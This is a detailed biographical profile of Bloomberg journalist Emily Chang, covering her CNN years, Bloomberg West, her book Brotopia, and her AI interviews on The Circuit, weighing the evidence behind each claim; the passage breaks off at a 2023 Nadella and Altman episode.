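# Emily Chang: Bloomberg journalist, host of The Circuit and author of Brotopia

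## Education, CNN and Bloomberg Technology, 2002 to 2022

Emily Chang is an American television journalist who covers the technology industry for Bloomberg. She anchored Bloomberg Television's daily technology programme from February 2011 to November 2022 and wrote *Brotopia* (2018), a book about why Silicon Valley has so few women. Since 2023 she has hosted *The Circuit*, an interview series filmed on location. Much of her recent work concerns AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI was one of many subjects she covered on daily television, and not the largest.

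### Harvard, local news and CNN

Chang, who comes from Hawaii, graduated magna cum laude from Harvard in 2002 with a degree in social studies, an interdisciplinary social science program. Her first job was as a news producer at NBC in New York, according to *Emily Chang*, Bloomberg Media's biography of her. She then spent three years as a reporter at KNSD, the NBC affiliate in San Diego, where she also filed reports for the cable channel MSNBC.

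Chang's five Emmy Awards date from her time in San Diego. They are regional Emmys, which honour local television, and she won them in the Pacific Southwest competition for news writing and specialty reporting. Her publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Emily Chang*, includes the word "regional", but Bloomberg's biography omits it.

She joined CNN in London in August 2007 and, according to Adweek, spent one year there and two in Beijing. In London she covered international news for *American Morning*, CNN's breakfast show. From Beijing she reported on the 2008 Olympics, North Korea's nuclear ambitions and Barack Obama's first trip to Asia as president. That trip led to the only story from her CNN years in which other news organisations reported on Chang herself.

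### The "Oba-Mao" T-shirt

Obama visited Shanghai and Beijing for four days in November 2009. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *As Obama Arrives in China, Police “Tuck away” Activists* (2009), dated 16 November, describes police across the country confining activists and petitioners to their homes, detaining them or making them leave town, apparently to keep them away from the president and the foreign press. At the same time, commercial regulators cracked down on a souvenir.

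For months Chinese shops had sold T-shirts of Obama in a Red Army uniform, in a pose associated with Mao Zedong. The front read "Serve the People" in Chinese and the back "Oba Mao" in English. Officials reportedly feared that the shirt would offend Obama on his visit. In China it was mostly a friendly joke. The Christian Science Monitor's *China bans 'Obamao' shirt, fearing offense to Obama* found it popular with young people who admired him. But a Beijing blogger told the newspaper that Americans who wore the design fiercely opposed the president, so the officials had some reason to worry.

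Chang had bought one of the shirts in a basement souvenir shop in Beijing and took it to Shanghai, where she visited the Yatai Xinyang market to see whether anyone was still selling Oba-Mao goods. She found none, so she held up her own shirt for the camera and announced, "This is the T-shirt everybody is talking about." Two passing security guards told her she had no permission to film there and tried, as she put it on CNN's blog, to "pry the shirt out of my cold, dead hands". After shouting and a scuffle, the guards held her for two hours, then let her go with the shirt.

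Reports from the time disagree on small points. Ariens, in *CNN Reporter Detained in China for Holding Anti-Obama T-Shirt*, says Chang was doing a live shot outside a metro stop. A story from the news agency AFP that Adweek carried says she was filming in a market and had tracked the shirt down after hearing of the ban. History News Network's *Emily Chang, CNN Reporter, Detained In Shanghai Over Obama-Mao T-Shirt*, an excerpt from the Huffington Post, says she bought it before the ban. All three say she was detained for two hours, but they all draw on what Chang and CNN published, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It is also unclear which rule the guards thought they were enforcing, because they gave the filming as their reason but reached for the shirt.

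Some later biographies wrongly date the episode to 2010, though Obama's visit took place in November 2009. They also describe the guards as police, whereas AFP and the Huffington Post both wrote of security guards.

The shirt seems to have become a detail in a broader piece about Shanghai preparing for Obama. Hujiang English's *奥巴马首次来沪 上海准备就绪* reprints an unsigned script whose wording matches the line AFP quoted from Chang. The script covers street security, then a clothing vendor who swears he never sold the shirts, then the brisk sales of Obama's books in Chinese translation.

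### Bloomberg West

Chang moved to Bloomberg in 2010. On 28 February 2011, Bloomberg Television launched *Bloomberg West*, hosted by Chang and Cory Johnson, a financial journalist and former hedge fund manager. The hour-long show aired live every weekday at 3 p.m. in San Francisco and 6 p.m. in New York, from a studio at Pier 3 on the San Francisco waterfront.

The show was meant to provide a West Coast perspective. American business news came largely from New York, close to the stock exchanges, while many of the companies that viewers wanted to hear about were in California or Washington State. Poynter's *Bloomberg TV launches tech-news show from SF* (2011) quoted the bureau chief, Jeff Taylor, on launch day as saying, "The whole world does not revolve around an East Coast perspective." Bloomberg's San Francisco bureau had 65 reporters and editors, up from 32 in 2007, according to Talking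 Biz News' *Bloomberg TV show to provide West Coast perspective* (2011). Its competitors CNBC and CNN were cutting back in the city at the time.

The programme was also planned for online distribution. Plesser (2011), who interviewed the executive producer, Ted Fine, reported that staff quickly cut the live hour into short clips for the web and also streamed the whole programme online. Fine thought this suited technology workers on the West Coast, who watched video more on computers than on television sets. Interviews therefore had to work both as segments of the live hour and as clips for people who had seen nothing else of the show.

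The first week gives a fair idea of what the programme covered. 7x7's *New Bloomberg Show's Anchors* lists live interviews with the chief executives of Comcast and Juniper, heavy coverage of Steve Jobs's surprise appearance to present the iPad 2, and a visit with IBM's chief technologist to discuss Watson, the AI system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Chang told the magazine that it was "an amazing moment in the history of technology" and that Facebook and Twitter were reshaping communications, social behaviour and diplomacy, citing the uprisings then under way in Egypt, Libya and Tunisia. She also wanted to use what she had learned in Beijing. China had some 450 million internet users and social networks that few Americans had heard of. She thought its censorship system was getting harder to maintain because people knew how to get round it with VPNs (services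 that disguise where an internet connection comes from). This was a common opinion in early 2011, when many people expected social media to weaken authoritarian governments, but it has proved a poor forecast for China.

Chang told the site Mediaite that her new show, *Bloomberg West*, was so unlike the rest of the network that when it came on "it'll be like you changed the channel" (Talking Biz News, *Bloomberg West a departure from the norm at Bloomberg Television*, 2011). In October 2016 Bloomberg brought its technology coverage together under one brand and renamed the programme *Bloomberg Technology*. By then Chang was well known enough that HBO's comedy *Silicon Valley* had her play herself in several episodes, interviewing the show's fictional founders.

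### Studio 1.0

Alongside the daily hour, Chang hosted *Studio 1.0*, a series of recorded conversations that usually ran for about 25 minutes. On a live daily show, the anchor has only a few minutes with each guest to discuss the day's news. *Studio 1.0* gave nearly all its time to one person, so Chang could ask a guest about childhood, strategy and scandal in the same interview.

The guests on Studio 1.0 were mostly people who ran companies. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Studio 1.0* lists 50 entries between August 2018 and October 2022, a few of them hosted by Chang's Bloomberg colleagues. Her interviewees included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Susan Wojcicki of YouTube and Bill Gates. Guests who weren't executives included Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and Safiya Noble,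 a scholar of bias in technology, who appeared on an October 2020 panel about the harms of social media. Other Bloomberg biographies also list Tim Cook, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and Jeff Bezos among her interviewees, but don't always name the programme.

Two of the 50 episode descriptions mention AI, those for Ginni Rometty, the former head of IBM, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Four mention bitcoin, blockchain or cryptocurrency. The descriptions are a crude measure of what was discussed, since a conversation can cover more than its description does, but they show what Bloomberg expected would attract listeners.

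In 2022 the series began publishing longer cuts of some interviews. The Jassy interview grew from under 24 minutes to almost 32, and one with Phil Spencer, who ran Microsoft's games business, grew from 24 minutes to more than 43.

### Two interviews about AI

The Pichai episode was released as a podcast on 30 November 2021. The transcript in Bloomberg's *Sundar Pichai* (2021) shows how Chang structured the interview. She began with Pichai's childhood in Chennai, where water was scarce, and used it to introduce Google's climate targets. She then moved on to Asia, competition with China and AI. After a break she asked about trust, Facebook and children's use of technology, and after another, about the staff walkout at Google and Elon Musk's gibe that talent goes to big technology companies to die. She ended with a round of quick questions (cricket or soccer, metaverse or real world).

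She asked two questions directly about AI. The first was how it would change people's lives in ten years, since its rapid progress was hard to grasp "in concrete terms". Pichai gave modest examples. He said that people would speak to their devices and understand any language, and that software would help radiologists decide which scans to look at first and perhaps offer a second opinion.

Chang then brought up fears that AI would "replicate the worst of society", noted that some came from Google's own researchers, and asked, "what scares you most about AI?" Pichai called AI "the most profound thing we're working on as humanity" and said that any technology has two sides. He took comfort in how early people had started to worry about AI, and wanted universities, governments and nonprofits, as well as companies, to examine it. He did not name anything that scared him, and Chang did not follow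 up before the programme went to a break.

Chang's question was a good one, but Pichai described a general attitude instead of the particular fear she had asked for. He had been more specific a few minutes earlier, when nobody had asked about risk. While discussing China, he brought up "AI safety" as a problem that the two countries would come to share, along with pandemics and climate change. Chang's next question about China was whether Google Search might return to the market there.

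The second interview came from the daily programme. In June 2022 Google placed Blake Lemoine, an engineer in its Responsible AI unit, on leave after he published conversations with LaMDA, the company's language model for dialogue, and claimed that it was sentient. Prater (2022) reported the suspension on 12 June in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*. Chang's interview with Lemoine followed on 23 June, the date that Upcarta's *Google Engineer on His Sentient AI Claim* (2022) gives for the video. Bloomberg's *Google's Sentient AI and Antitrust Bills*, the podcast listing for that day's show, calls Lemoine a former employee, although Google had not yet dismissed him. The same episode covered antitrust bills in Congress and a Supreme Court ruling on guns.

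Chang and Lemoine discussed the experiments behind his claim and the reasons for his suspension. In a description quoted by Israel365 News, Lemoine said he told LaMDA to imagine being a religious officiant in various places and asked which religion it would belong to. It might answer Southern Baptist for Alabama and Catholic for Brazil. He wanted to know whether the model understood which religions were common in each place or was overgeneralising from its training data. He made the questions progressively harder and finally asked about Israel, where he thought any answer would show bias. LaMDA replied that it would belong to the one true religion, the Jedi order. Lemoine laughed and concluded that the model had recognised a trick question.

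Perhaps it had, in some sense. But the test was designed to measure knowledge and handling of context, so a clever answer is evidence of those and little evidence about whether the system feels anything. Google's description of LaMDA, which insideHPC's *Video Highlights* (2022) reprinted beside the interview, suggests a simpler explanation: engineers trained the model on dialogue to predict which words come next, and people had been joking about the Jedi as a religion for years. Besides citing his experiments, Lemoine said that his claims came from his experience as a Christian priest. When Google fired him, it called the claims "wholly unfounded" and said that LaMDA had been through eleven reviews.

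### Leaving the daily programme

Chang presented *Bloomberg Technology* for the last time on 10 November 2022. Ed Ludlow in San Francisco and Caroline Hyde in New York took over the next day. Keys, in *Emily Chang steps down as host of Bloomberg Technology*, wrote that she had hosted the show for 12 years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Emily Chang* gives the same figure. But the programme had existed for only 11 years and eight months. Chang had worked at Bloomberg for roughly 12 years.

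She was staying at Bloomberg. The stated reason for the change was a new venture in original video covering technology, business and culture. She and her team planned to turn *Studio 1.0* into a weekly programme in which she would travel to her guests and combine sit-down interviews with field reporting. She also planned to develop short series on single subjects. The plan became *The Circuit* in 2023.

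*Chang departing Bloomberg Technology show* (Roush, 2022) relayed the announcement, with the influence of video apps like TikTok and the hype around crypto as examples of what the new programme might cover. AI was not among these examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twenty days after Chang's last daily broadcast.

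## Brotopia, the 2018 book on women in Silicon Valley

While she anchored *Bloomberg Technology*, Chang spent about two years on a book about why so few women worked in the industry she covered. Portfolio, a Penguin imprint, published *Brotopia: Breaking Up the Boys' Club of Silicon Valley* on 6 February 2018. Chang drew on more than 200 interviews, most of which she conducted for the book.

Chang started work on the book before the 2016 presidential election, when she found it hard to persuade women to talk. She told Refinery29 (2018) that she met some of them several times before they trusted her. More came forward after February 2017, when Susan Fowler, a former engineer at Uber, published an account of sexual harassment at the company.

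In the book's introduction, which Barnes & Noble reprints, Chang asks what went wrong, how women were "pushed to the sidelines" and what can be done about it. Technology companies usually blame the shortage of women on a "pipeline problem", meaning that few women study computing. Chang argues that the industry created this problem itself. In her account, employers settled early on a narrow idea of what a programmer was like, investors later did the same for founders, and the men who fitted these ideas hired and funded others like themselves.

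Chang starts with the decline of women in computing. Women received almost 40% of American computer science degrees in 1984 and 22% when she wrote. (In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton she gave the figures as 37% and 18%.) Their share of computing jobs fell from 36% in 1991 to about a quarter. Meanwhile, women reached parity with men among law and medical graduates. This comparison helps her case because it rules out any explanation that would apply equally to all professions that men once dominated, though it doesn't show what was different about computing.

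### The personality test

Part of Chang's explanation goes back to the 1960s, when companies needed programmers and didn't know how to recognise a good one. A large software company, System Development Corporation, hired two psychologists, William Cannon and Dallis Perry, to work out what sort of person suited the job. They profiled 1,378 programmers, of whom 186 were women, according to Tech Book of the Month, a site that summarises books. They used the answers to build a scoring key that let recruiters and careers advisers compare an applicant's interests with those of working programmers.

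In their 1966 paper, the psychologists reported that programmers loved puzzles and tended to like research and taking risks. Thoughtworks notes that programmers were otherwise much like other white-collar workers, with one striking exception, which Chang quotes in the psychologists' words: they "dislike activities involving close personal interaction".

Chang argues that employers who look for people who dislike others will hire far more men than women, and that no research shows such people are better programmers. As many as two-thirds of employers used assessments that looked for this trait through the 1980s, according to Porchlight Books' review *Brotopia*, which quotes the book at length. The men they hired became the popular image of a programmer.

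The study's design supports Chang on one point, that a recruiter who used the profile was selecting people who resembled existing programmers. Cannon and Perry recorded what programmers liked rather than how well they programmed, and about 86% of their sample were men. Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of computing, also found bias in the aptitude tests that employers used alongside personality profiles. According to Stanford University's account of his work, these tests relied on mathematical puzzles, which may have favoured men because men took more maths at school, and the answers circulated in college fraternities and other all-male clubs.

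It is less clear how much of the later decline the tests explain. Women's share of computer science degrees rose throughout the 1970s, while employers were using the tests, and fell only after 1984, so the tests can't be the whole cause. Rosser, in a reader's notes on the book, also titled *Brotopia*, mentions another cause that fits the date better. In the 1980s universities had too few staff to meet demand for computer science, so they gave priority to applicants who had already programmed, mostly boys who had used computers as children. Chang told Knowledge at Wharton that several things "became self-perpetuating". That explanation is more plausible than a single cause but harder to test.

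The argument also depends on men and women differing a good deal, on average, in how much they like dealing with people. Yet when Chang discusses James Damore, the Google engineer who argued in a 2017 memo that biology partly explained the shortage of women in technology, she quotes psychologists who call most such differences small, inconsistent and cultural in origin. MacWright (2020), a software developer, complains in a critical review that this is the only place where she hesitates to treat the sexes as essentially different. By contrast, Sean Welsh, a software engineer who reviewed the book for Quillette in October 2018, thought that differences in what men and women want from work explained the gap better than a boys' club did, and that Chang offered anecdotes where she needed statistical or causal analysis.

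### The Lena image

*Brotopia* opens with the story of a *Playboy* photograph that was used in computing research. In 1973 William Pratt's team at the University of Southern California was trying to turn photographs into digital data and needed detailed pictures for its experiments. A student had brought in the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*, and the team cropped its centrefold, of the Swedish model Lena Söderberg, to her face and bare shoulder. Pratt told Chang that it was a good technical choice because the feather on Söderberg's hat had a lot of fine detail that was hard to encode. The team shared its pictures so that other researchers could try their algorithms on the same originals, and "Lena" became a standard test image that was used for decades.

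Chang found Pratt through an old message board, and he told her that no reporter had asked him about the picture before. He said the choice "was not sexist" and that nobody could have taken offence, because there were no women in the room. Chang considers the original decision ignorant and juvenile at worst. She is more concerned that engineers kept using the picture for more than forty years, which she calls a "harbinger" of much less innocent behaviour. When Jeff Seideman, who campaigned to keep the image in use, said that after so long "it's just pixels", she took the remark as an example of the problem.

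Deanna Needell, a mathematician at UCLA, told Chang that when she came across the image in a textbook as a student, the boys were giggling and she realised she was the only woman in the class. In 2013 she and Rachel Ward responded by testing an image-processing technique on a photograph of Fabio, an Italian male model, with his permission.

Needell believes the image is one reason women fell behind in technology. Her story is good evidence that it made her feel out of place, but she stayed in the field, and the picture was already circulating during the decade when women's share of degrees was rising. The image is more convincing as an illustration of the culture than as a cause of the decline, and Chang mostly uses it that way.

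### PayPal and Google

Chang writes that by the late 1990s the ideal recruit had changed from the antisocial nerd to the confident young risk-taker. Her main example is PayPal, the online payments company. Peter Thiel recruited friends from Stanford, several of whom had worked with him on a conservative student newspaper, and his co-founder Max Levchin recruited from the computer science department at the University of Illinois. None of the first engineers were women, and one founder told Chang that they "didn't know any."

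PayPal's alumni became known as the "PayPal Mafia" because they later funded one another's companies. One of them, Keith Rabois, described PayPal to Chang as a "perfect validation of merit". She replies in the book that it is "simply ridiculous" to suppose that these men happened to know the most talented people available. She also traces the word "meritocracy" to a 1958 satire by Michael Young, who meant it as a warning.

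At PayPal, at least, the evidence does show a cause. The founders have said that they hired people they knew, and that they knew only men. Nobody can say how a more mixed team would have done, so PayPal's success doesn't refute Chang or show whether hiring friends hurt the company. Her larger claim, that PayPal's habits spread through the industry, rests on the wealth and influence of the company's alumni.

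Chang contrasts this with Google, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made a point of hiring women early on. She credits three of them with much of the company's success. Susan Wojcicki helped develop its advertising products and persuaded the founders to buy YouTube. Marissa Mayer, its first female engineer, shaped the sparse home page. Sheryl Sandberg built up the advertising business. Chang argues that Google later put more emphasis on filling jobs quickly. By 2017, women held 31% of its jobs and 20% of its technical jobs, about average for the industry.

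This is a before-and-after story about a single company, and three outstanding careers are weak evidence of what proportion of the early staff were women. The contrast with PayPal is also less clear-cut because Wojcicki met Page and Brin by renting them her garage, for $1,700 a month. Personal connections got her in, just as they got Thiel's friends into PayPal, but Google's founders happened to know a woman with an MBA and experience at Intel, and they wanted to hire women.

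### Venture capital

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in exchange for a share of them, decide which founders get a chance. Chang reports that in 2016 women made up 7% of partners at top funds, and companies led by women received 2% of venture funding. She traces part of this to founders who came out of the dot-com crash rich, became investors and kept their old idea of who should run a technology company. Sandberg told her that investors who wanted the next Bill Gates or Mark Zuckerberg were "pattern matching", or looking for someone who resembled them. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, a partner at Sequoia, one of the best-known firms, said that it "won't lower their standards" just to hire women.

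Katrina Lake's experience is Chang's best example. Fifty investors turned down her online styling service, Stitch Fix, before one said yes, and she later took it public at a value of about $2 billion. But investors turn down many successful founders, so one would need to know how often they reject comparable men to tell whether they rejected Lake because she is a woman. The 2% figure likewise doesn't account for how many women sought funding.

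Chang also cites research that found higher profits at companies with more women in leadership, and she suggests that the first dot-com boom might have had fewer spectacular failures if more women had been involved. The research found only an association. If investors demand more of women than of men, the women who get funded will tend to run better companies. That would support her belief that women face bias, but it wouldn't show that appointing more women raises profits.

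### Drinking and harassment

*‘You Get Sexual Advances 24/7’* (Chang, 2018), an excerpt from the book, describes a dinner Chang held at her home for a dozen female engineers a few weeks after Fowler's post. Laura Holmes, by then a senior product manager at Google, said that during a 2008 internship at a start-up, a drunk colleague had put his hand round her neck and tried to choke her when she wanted to leave a nightclub. The start-up had no human resources department, and she went back to work the next day. Ana Medina described kegs of beer on several floors at Uber and drunk colleagues who propositioned her.

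Many of the women said that if they refused to drink with the men, they seemed uptight and missed the conversations in which teams bonded. Joining in put their reputations, and sometimes their safety, at risk.

Tracy Chou, another guest, had helped make data on women in technology public. In 2013, as an engineer at Pinterest, she heard Sandberg tell a conference that the number of women in technology was falling, and wondered where the numbers were. She published an essay calling on companies to release theirs and, with her employer's permission, revealed that 12% of Pinterest's engineers were women. Apple, Google and Facebook followed with their own figures in 2014. Much of the statistical case in *Brotopia* depends on such disclosures.

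The dinner shows how harassment could go unrecorded. Holmes told nobody else at her company about the attack, and Chou, who said colleagues hit on her every other day when she was an intern at Google, didn't complain at the time. The dinner can't show how common harassment was, because Chang chose the guests and Fowler's post had set the subject. Chang adds that women were leaving jobs in technology and engineering more than twice as fast as men. Harassment probably accounts for some of that, but the figure doesn't separate it from pay, promotion or family.

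### The dispute over the Vanity Fair excerpt

The chapter on sex parties drew the most attention. *Vanity Fair* published an excerpt on 2 January 2018, five weeks before the book came out. According to the summary in *The Disturbing Details of Silicon Valley's Underground Sex Party Scene* (Korosec, 2018), prominent investors, founders and executives regularly attended parties where women heavily outnumbered men and guests took the drug MDMA, sometimes in tablets shaped like company logos. Chang wrote that nobody had to go, but that women lost either way. If they stayed away, they missed business conversations, and if they went, investors stopped taking them seriously. Entrepreneur Esther Crawford told Chang on the record that an investor had found it hard to see her as anything but "a potential hookup".

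One passage describes a party in June 2017 at the home of Steve Jurvetson, then a partner at the venture capital firm DFJ. An anonymous guest, "Jane Doe", told Chang that people lay on white faux fur and stroked one another in a "cuddle puddle", and that a venture capitalist dressed as a bunny offered her MDMA.

Elon Musk attended the party. Chang did not name him, although Fortune (2025) has since written that her book placed him there. Scott reported at the time, in *Elon Musk Says He Didn't Know He Was Attending an Alleged Silicon*, that another guest, the entrepreneur Paul Biggar, had named Musk in a blog post. Musk called Chang's article "salacious nonsense" and accused her of confusing San Francisco sex clubs with dull investors' parties. He said there was "zero sex or nudity anywhere" and that he went to sleep at about 1 a.m.

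Business Insider's *Elon Musk and other guests dispute that a notorious Silicon Valley gathering* collected other accounts. Mason Hartman, who stayed until 5 a.m., saw no sex or nudity and only tame cuddling, almost all of it between couples, but she confirmed that there was a "cuddle space". Biggar saw no sex or drugs either, but he objected to a cuddle puddle at an official company party, where investors had power over the founders they had invited. DFJ said it was "dismayed to learn of behavior at the party" that went against its culture, but declined to specify the behaviour. Jurvetson had left the firm in November 2017 after an investigation into his personal conduct.

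These accounts agree more than the headlines suggested. The cuddling isn't really in dispute, and DFJ's statement strongly suggests that something worth reporting happened. But Musk, Hartman and Biggar all said they saw no sex there, and Jane Doe is the only source for the offer of drugs.

Chang defended her reporting on the parties as a whole. In CNN's *Syria's War Enters A New Phase Of Violence; Silicon Valley's Boys' Club* (2018), she told Christiane Amanpour that she had come to the subject "without an agenda", that she had spoken to more than three dozen men and women who took part, and that the parties were more about power than sex. Her many sources make it likely that such parties took place and that women faced worse consequences than men for attending, but they don't establish what happened at Jurvetson's house.

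### Reviews and the book club

Reviewers disagreed about how much the party chapter mattered. In *Knocking at the door of tech's boys' club*, a Reuters Breakingviews review, Saba called the chapter mostly an outlier in an otherwise "wonky" book full of statistics. A reviewer for Porchlight Books, a business bookseller, ranked *Brotopia* among the best industry histories they had read.

Jennifer Szalai's review for the New York Times, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, was mixed. She admired the "blistering" chapter on PayPal but found the one on parties "light on named sources". She was more critical of Chang's admiration for Sandberg, saying that Chang accepted Sandberg's familiar lines about women in leadership without question. Szalai thought Chang was on to something important but that the book "doesn't quite do it justice". The publisher's page quotes her remark that *Brotopia* is "more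 than a business book" but omits that reservation. MacWright made a related complaint about access, noting that for the chapter on Slack, the workplace messaging company, Chang interviewed only its head, Stewart Butterfield, and the engineer Erica Joy Baker.

Brotopia was longlisted for the Financial Times Business Book of the Year Award in 2018. In April 2019 it was the monthly pick of the book club run by PBS NewsHour and the New York Times, and Chang answered readers' questions on the programme on 30 April. One reader asked what journalistic standards she had applied in reporting on the sex parties. She replied that she had spoken to "dozens and dozens of people". Another asked whether other industries were as bad. Chang said bro culture was everywhere, but Silicon Valley was worse than finance. She said the top banks employed about as many women as men, though few women led them, and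 had established human resources departments that many start-ups lacked.

She saw some change by then. About 20,000 Google employees had walked out over the company's handling of sexual misconduct, and Google had then revised some of its policies. Almost half of Amazon's board members were women. But the workforce figures at Google and Facebook had hardly changed, and companies led by women still received 2% of venture funding.

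### Who builds AI

Chang's concern with AI in *Brotopia* follows from her argument about hiring. She writes that "if robots are going to run the world", or at least play "a hugely critical role in our future", then "men shouldn't be programming them alone". She told Knowledge at Wharton that men were about to build a wave of new technology, including AI and virtual reality, almost entirely by themselves, and that the industry risked writing its discrimination into "the algorithms of the future".

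Her evidence comes from ordinary products. The first version of Apple's health app could track blood alcohol but not menstruation. As late as 2016, voice assistants such as Siri gave useful information at once when told about a heart attack, but responded to "I'm being raped" by saying they didn't understand.

A team with more women would plausibly have noticed these failures sooner, although Chang doesn't show who worked on either product. Bias that a system picks up from its training data is a different problem, because a more mixed team might look for it sooner but would still need a way to remove it. Chang returned to these questions in 2023, when she interviewed the industry critics Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Ifeoma Ozoma.

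## The Circuit and Posthuman: how Chang came to cover AI, 2023 and 2024

*The Circuit* began in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg had relaunched its documentary arm, Bloomberg Originals, that February to make series for several platforms, according to Bloomberg Media's *Emily Chang’s Emmy-Nominated Bloomberg Originals Series “The Circuit” Returns for Season 3* (2025). Chang is the host and executive producer, and she usually visits her guests. In the first season, she toured Mattel's design centre for a Barbie episode and baked cookies at the house of Airbnb head Brian Chesky while they compared views on AI.

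The first episode was about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. It ran for 24 minutes on video, according to Apple TV's *The Circuit* (2023), and 49 minutes as a podcast, according to MyPodcastData's *Explorez tous les épisodes du podcast The Circuit with Emily Chang*. Eleven more podcast episodes followed by 1 September, with guests such as Hailey Bieber on her skincare company and the founders of the women's football club Angel City. Three of the twelve podcast episodes were mainly about AI.

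### Inside OpenAI, June 2023

The Circuit's *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT* came out on 16 June 2023. Chang's guests were Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who had backed OpenAI early and served on its board.

Chang asked Murati to explain ChatGPT in simple terms. Murati said OpenAI had trained a neural network on a huge amount of data to predict the next word in a sentence, and that its ability to write, and even to code, came from this one goal. Chang then asked why the chatbot couldn't sometimes say "I don't know". Murati answered that the goal was to predict the next word, not to predict it reliably or safely, so correctness was hard to build in afterwards. Chang also wondered why the industry used a word as human as "hallucination" for a machine's mistakes.

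Chang brought up the fear that AI could lead to human extinction and asked Murati, "Are those people wrong?" Murati answered that systems able to set their own goals might decide that those goals weren't aligned with ours. But she didn't think recent months had changed the risk, and she wanted developers to learn on present problems while the stakes were low. Musk and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Murati agreed with many of its points about risk, but doubted that safety could be "reduced to a parameter set by a letter" and asked which countries would comply.

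Chang was more persistent about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defined as computers that learn and reason at least as well as people. She asked whether it was decades away and whether it was coming sooner than Murati had expected when she started. Murati wasn't sure about either. When Chang asked whether people even wanted AGI, Murati replied that holding back the pursuit of knowledge would be a mistake. Chang then suggested that the train had left the station and we should stay on it, and Murati answered, "That's one way to put it for now."

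Hoffman invested in AI companies, sat on Microsoft's board and had left OpenAI's board because of the appearance of a conflict of interest. Chang raised his resignation and asked whether OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm, had pulled a "bait and switch". He explained why it needed capital, and when she asked again, he said no, OpenAI had made the change transparently. Earlier, in reply to Musk's complaint that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI, he had said that the nonprofit controlled the commercial arm "in every way that really matters".

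Five months later the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and made Murati interim chief, which Fortune covered in *Mira Murati is suddenly in charge at OpenAI* (2023). The board did have the power Hoffman described, but Altman returned within a week, which suggests that formal control mattered less than Hoffman had implied.

Chang was not yet sure how long the excitement would last. She told Hoffman that AI pitches filled her inbox, as pitches for crypto had the year before and for self-driving cars before that, and asked how anyone knew this wasn't "the next bubble". Hoffman thought generative AI would affect more industries than either.

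### Gebru, Noble and Ozoma, July 2023

For her next AI episode, Chang visited Ifeoma Ozoma, a former public policy manager at Pinterest, at her home on a farm in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble joined them. Gebru had researched AI ethics at Google until she left in a dispute over a paper on large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She had since founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Noble, a UCLA professor who had appeared on *Studio 1.0* in 2020, wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, about racism in search engines. Chang introduced the conversation, Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023), by comparing the non-disclosure agreements that technology workers sign to "a vow of silence".

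She used the episode to follow up on her interview with Murati. According to press reports, workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour making ChatGPT's answers less toxic. Murati had told Chang that OpenAI chose the contractor for its known safety standards and had since stopped working with it. When Chang repeated this to her three guests, Gebru said it was "a known tactic" to use a contractor so that somebody else is accountable, and Noble said technology companies had copied it from the fashion industry. Gebru also described a worker who labelled AI output and suffered from post-traumatic stress. He found artificial material worse than real material because he went home wondering whether people really did such things. Murati had mentioned wellness standards, but viewers needed both interviews to see how little that told them about the work.

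Gebru worried most about the concentration of power. Companies were aiming for a single model that would do everything, including the work of doctors and lawyers, and everyone else would have to rent access to it. She expected employers to replace artists with image generators that were merely good enough. She also expected a flood of synthetic media to create more content moderation jobs, which she considered bad jobs. She compared AI with the car. People protested when cars first killed pedestrians, but by the time governments acted, society had rebuilt itself around driving.

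Noble was most concerned about predictions that close off opportunities. Universities use software to estimate which applicants will graduate in four years, and she said she would have failed such a test because she worked thirty hours a week as a student. Ozoma warned about systems that people cannot opt out of, such as those that influence kidney treatment for Black patients, decide on mortgages or match faces in police databases. She also disliked that chatbots gave one answer without showing its sources, so readers could not check it.

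Chang noted that Altman, Hoffman, Pichai and Musk all said they wanted AI to benefit society, and asked her guests how their views differed. Noble answered that the companies had adopted their critics' language and then put themselves in charge of solving the problems. She wanted some kinds of AI abolished and was not convinced that AI could be used for good.

All three rejected the pause letter. Gebru called it "completely unhinged" because it treated AI as a mysterious power and distracted from harms that ordinary algorithms were already causing. Noble thought the signatories wanted rivals to slow down so they could catch up, and Gebru pointed out that Musk had announced his own chatbot soon after signing. That is a fair point about Musk, but it is weak evidence about signatories who had no AI company, and even a self-interested person can be right about a risk. Chang didn't raise either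 objection. She asked about extinction or an AI apocalypse in both of her interviews with OpenAI's leaders that summer, but none of the seven guests in her three AI episodes was an outside researcher who thought the danger was serious and could argue that at length.

Chang's choice of guests continues the theme of *Brotopia*. Three Black women described being ignored or punished in companies that, as Chang reminded them, mostly employed white men. Ozoma had persuaded Pinterest to stop promoting former slave plantations as wedding venues. More than fifty articles praised the company for it, and her manager then marked her down for bias. But the guests' remedies go further than the book's. Chang had argued there that men shouldn't program the machines of the future alone. Gebru and Ozoma had worked inside the companies and still couldn't change them, so they put more faith in regulation and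 in protection for people who speak out. Ozoma had helped pass California's Silenced No More Act, which stops employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide certain kinds of mistreatment, and had created a handbook for technology workers considering going public.

Ozoma also criticised journalists, saying that almost every outlet rushed to cover new products with talking points from company publicists. Chang replied that it mattered who told the stories and whose voices they raised. She closed the episode with statements from Pinterest and Google. Google said it had launched its chatbot, Bard, as an experiment because language models had "known limitations".

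### Nadella and Altman, August 2023

Three weeks later Chang returned to interviewing executives in The Circuit's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023). The episode combines an interview with Satya Nadella of Microsoft and a shorter one with Altman, whom she met backstage at a Bloomberg conference after his tour of world capitals.

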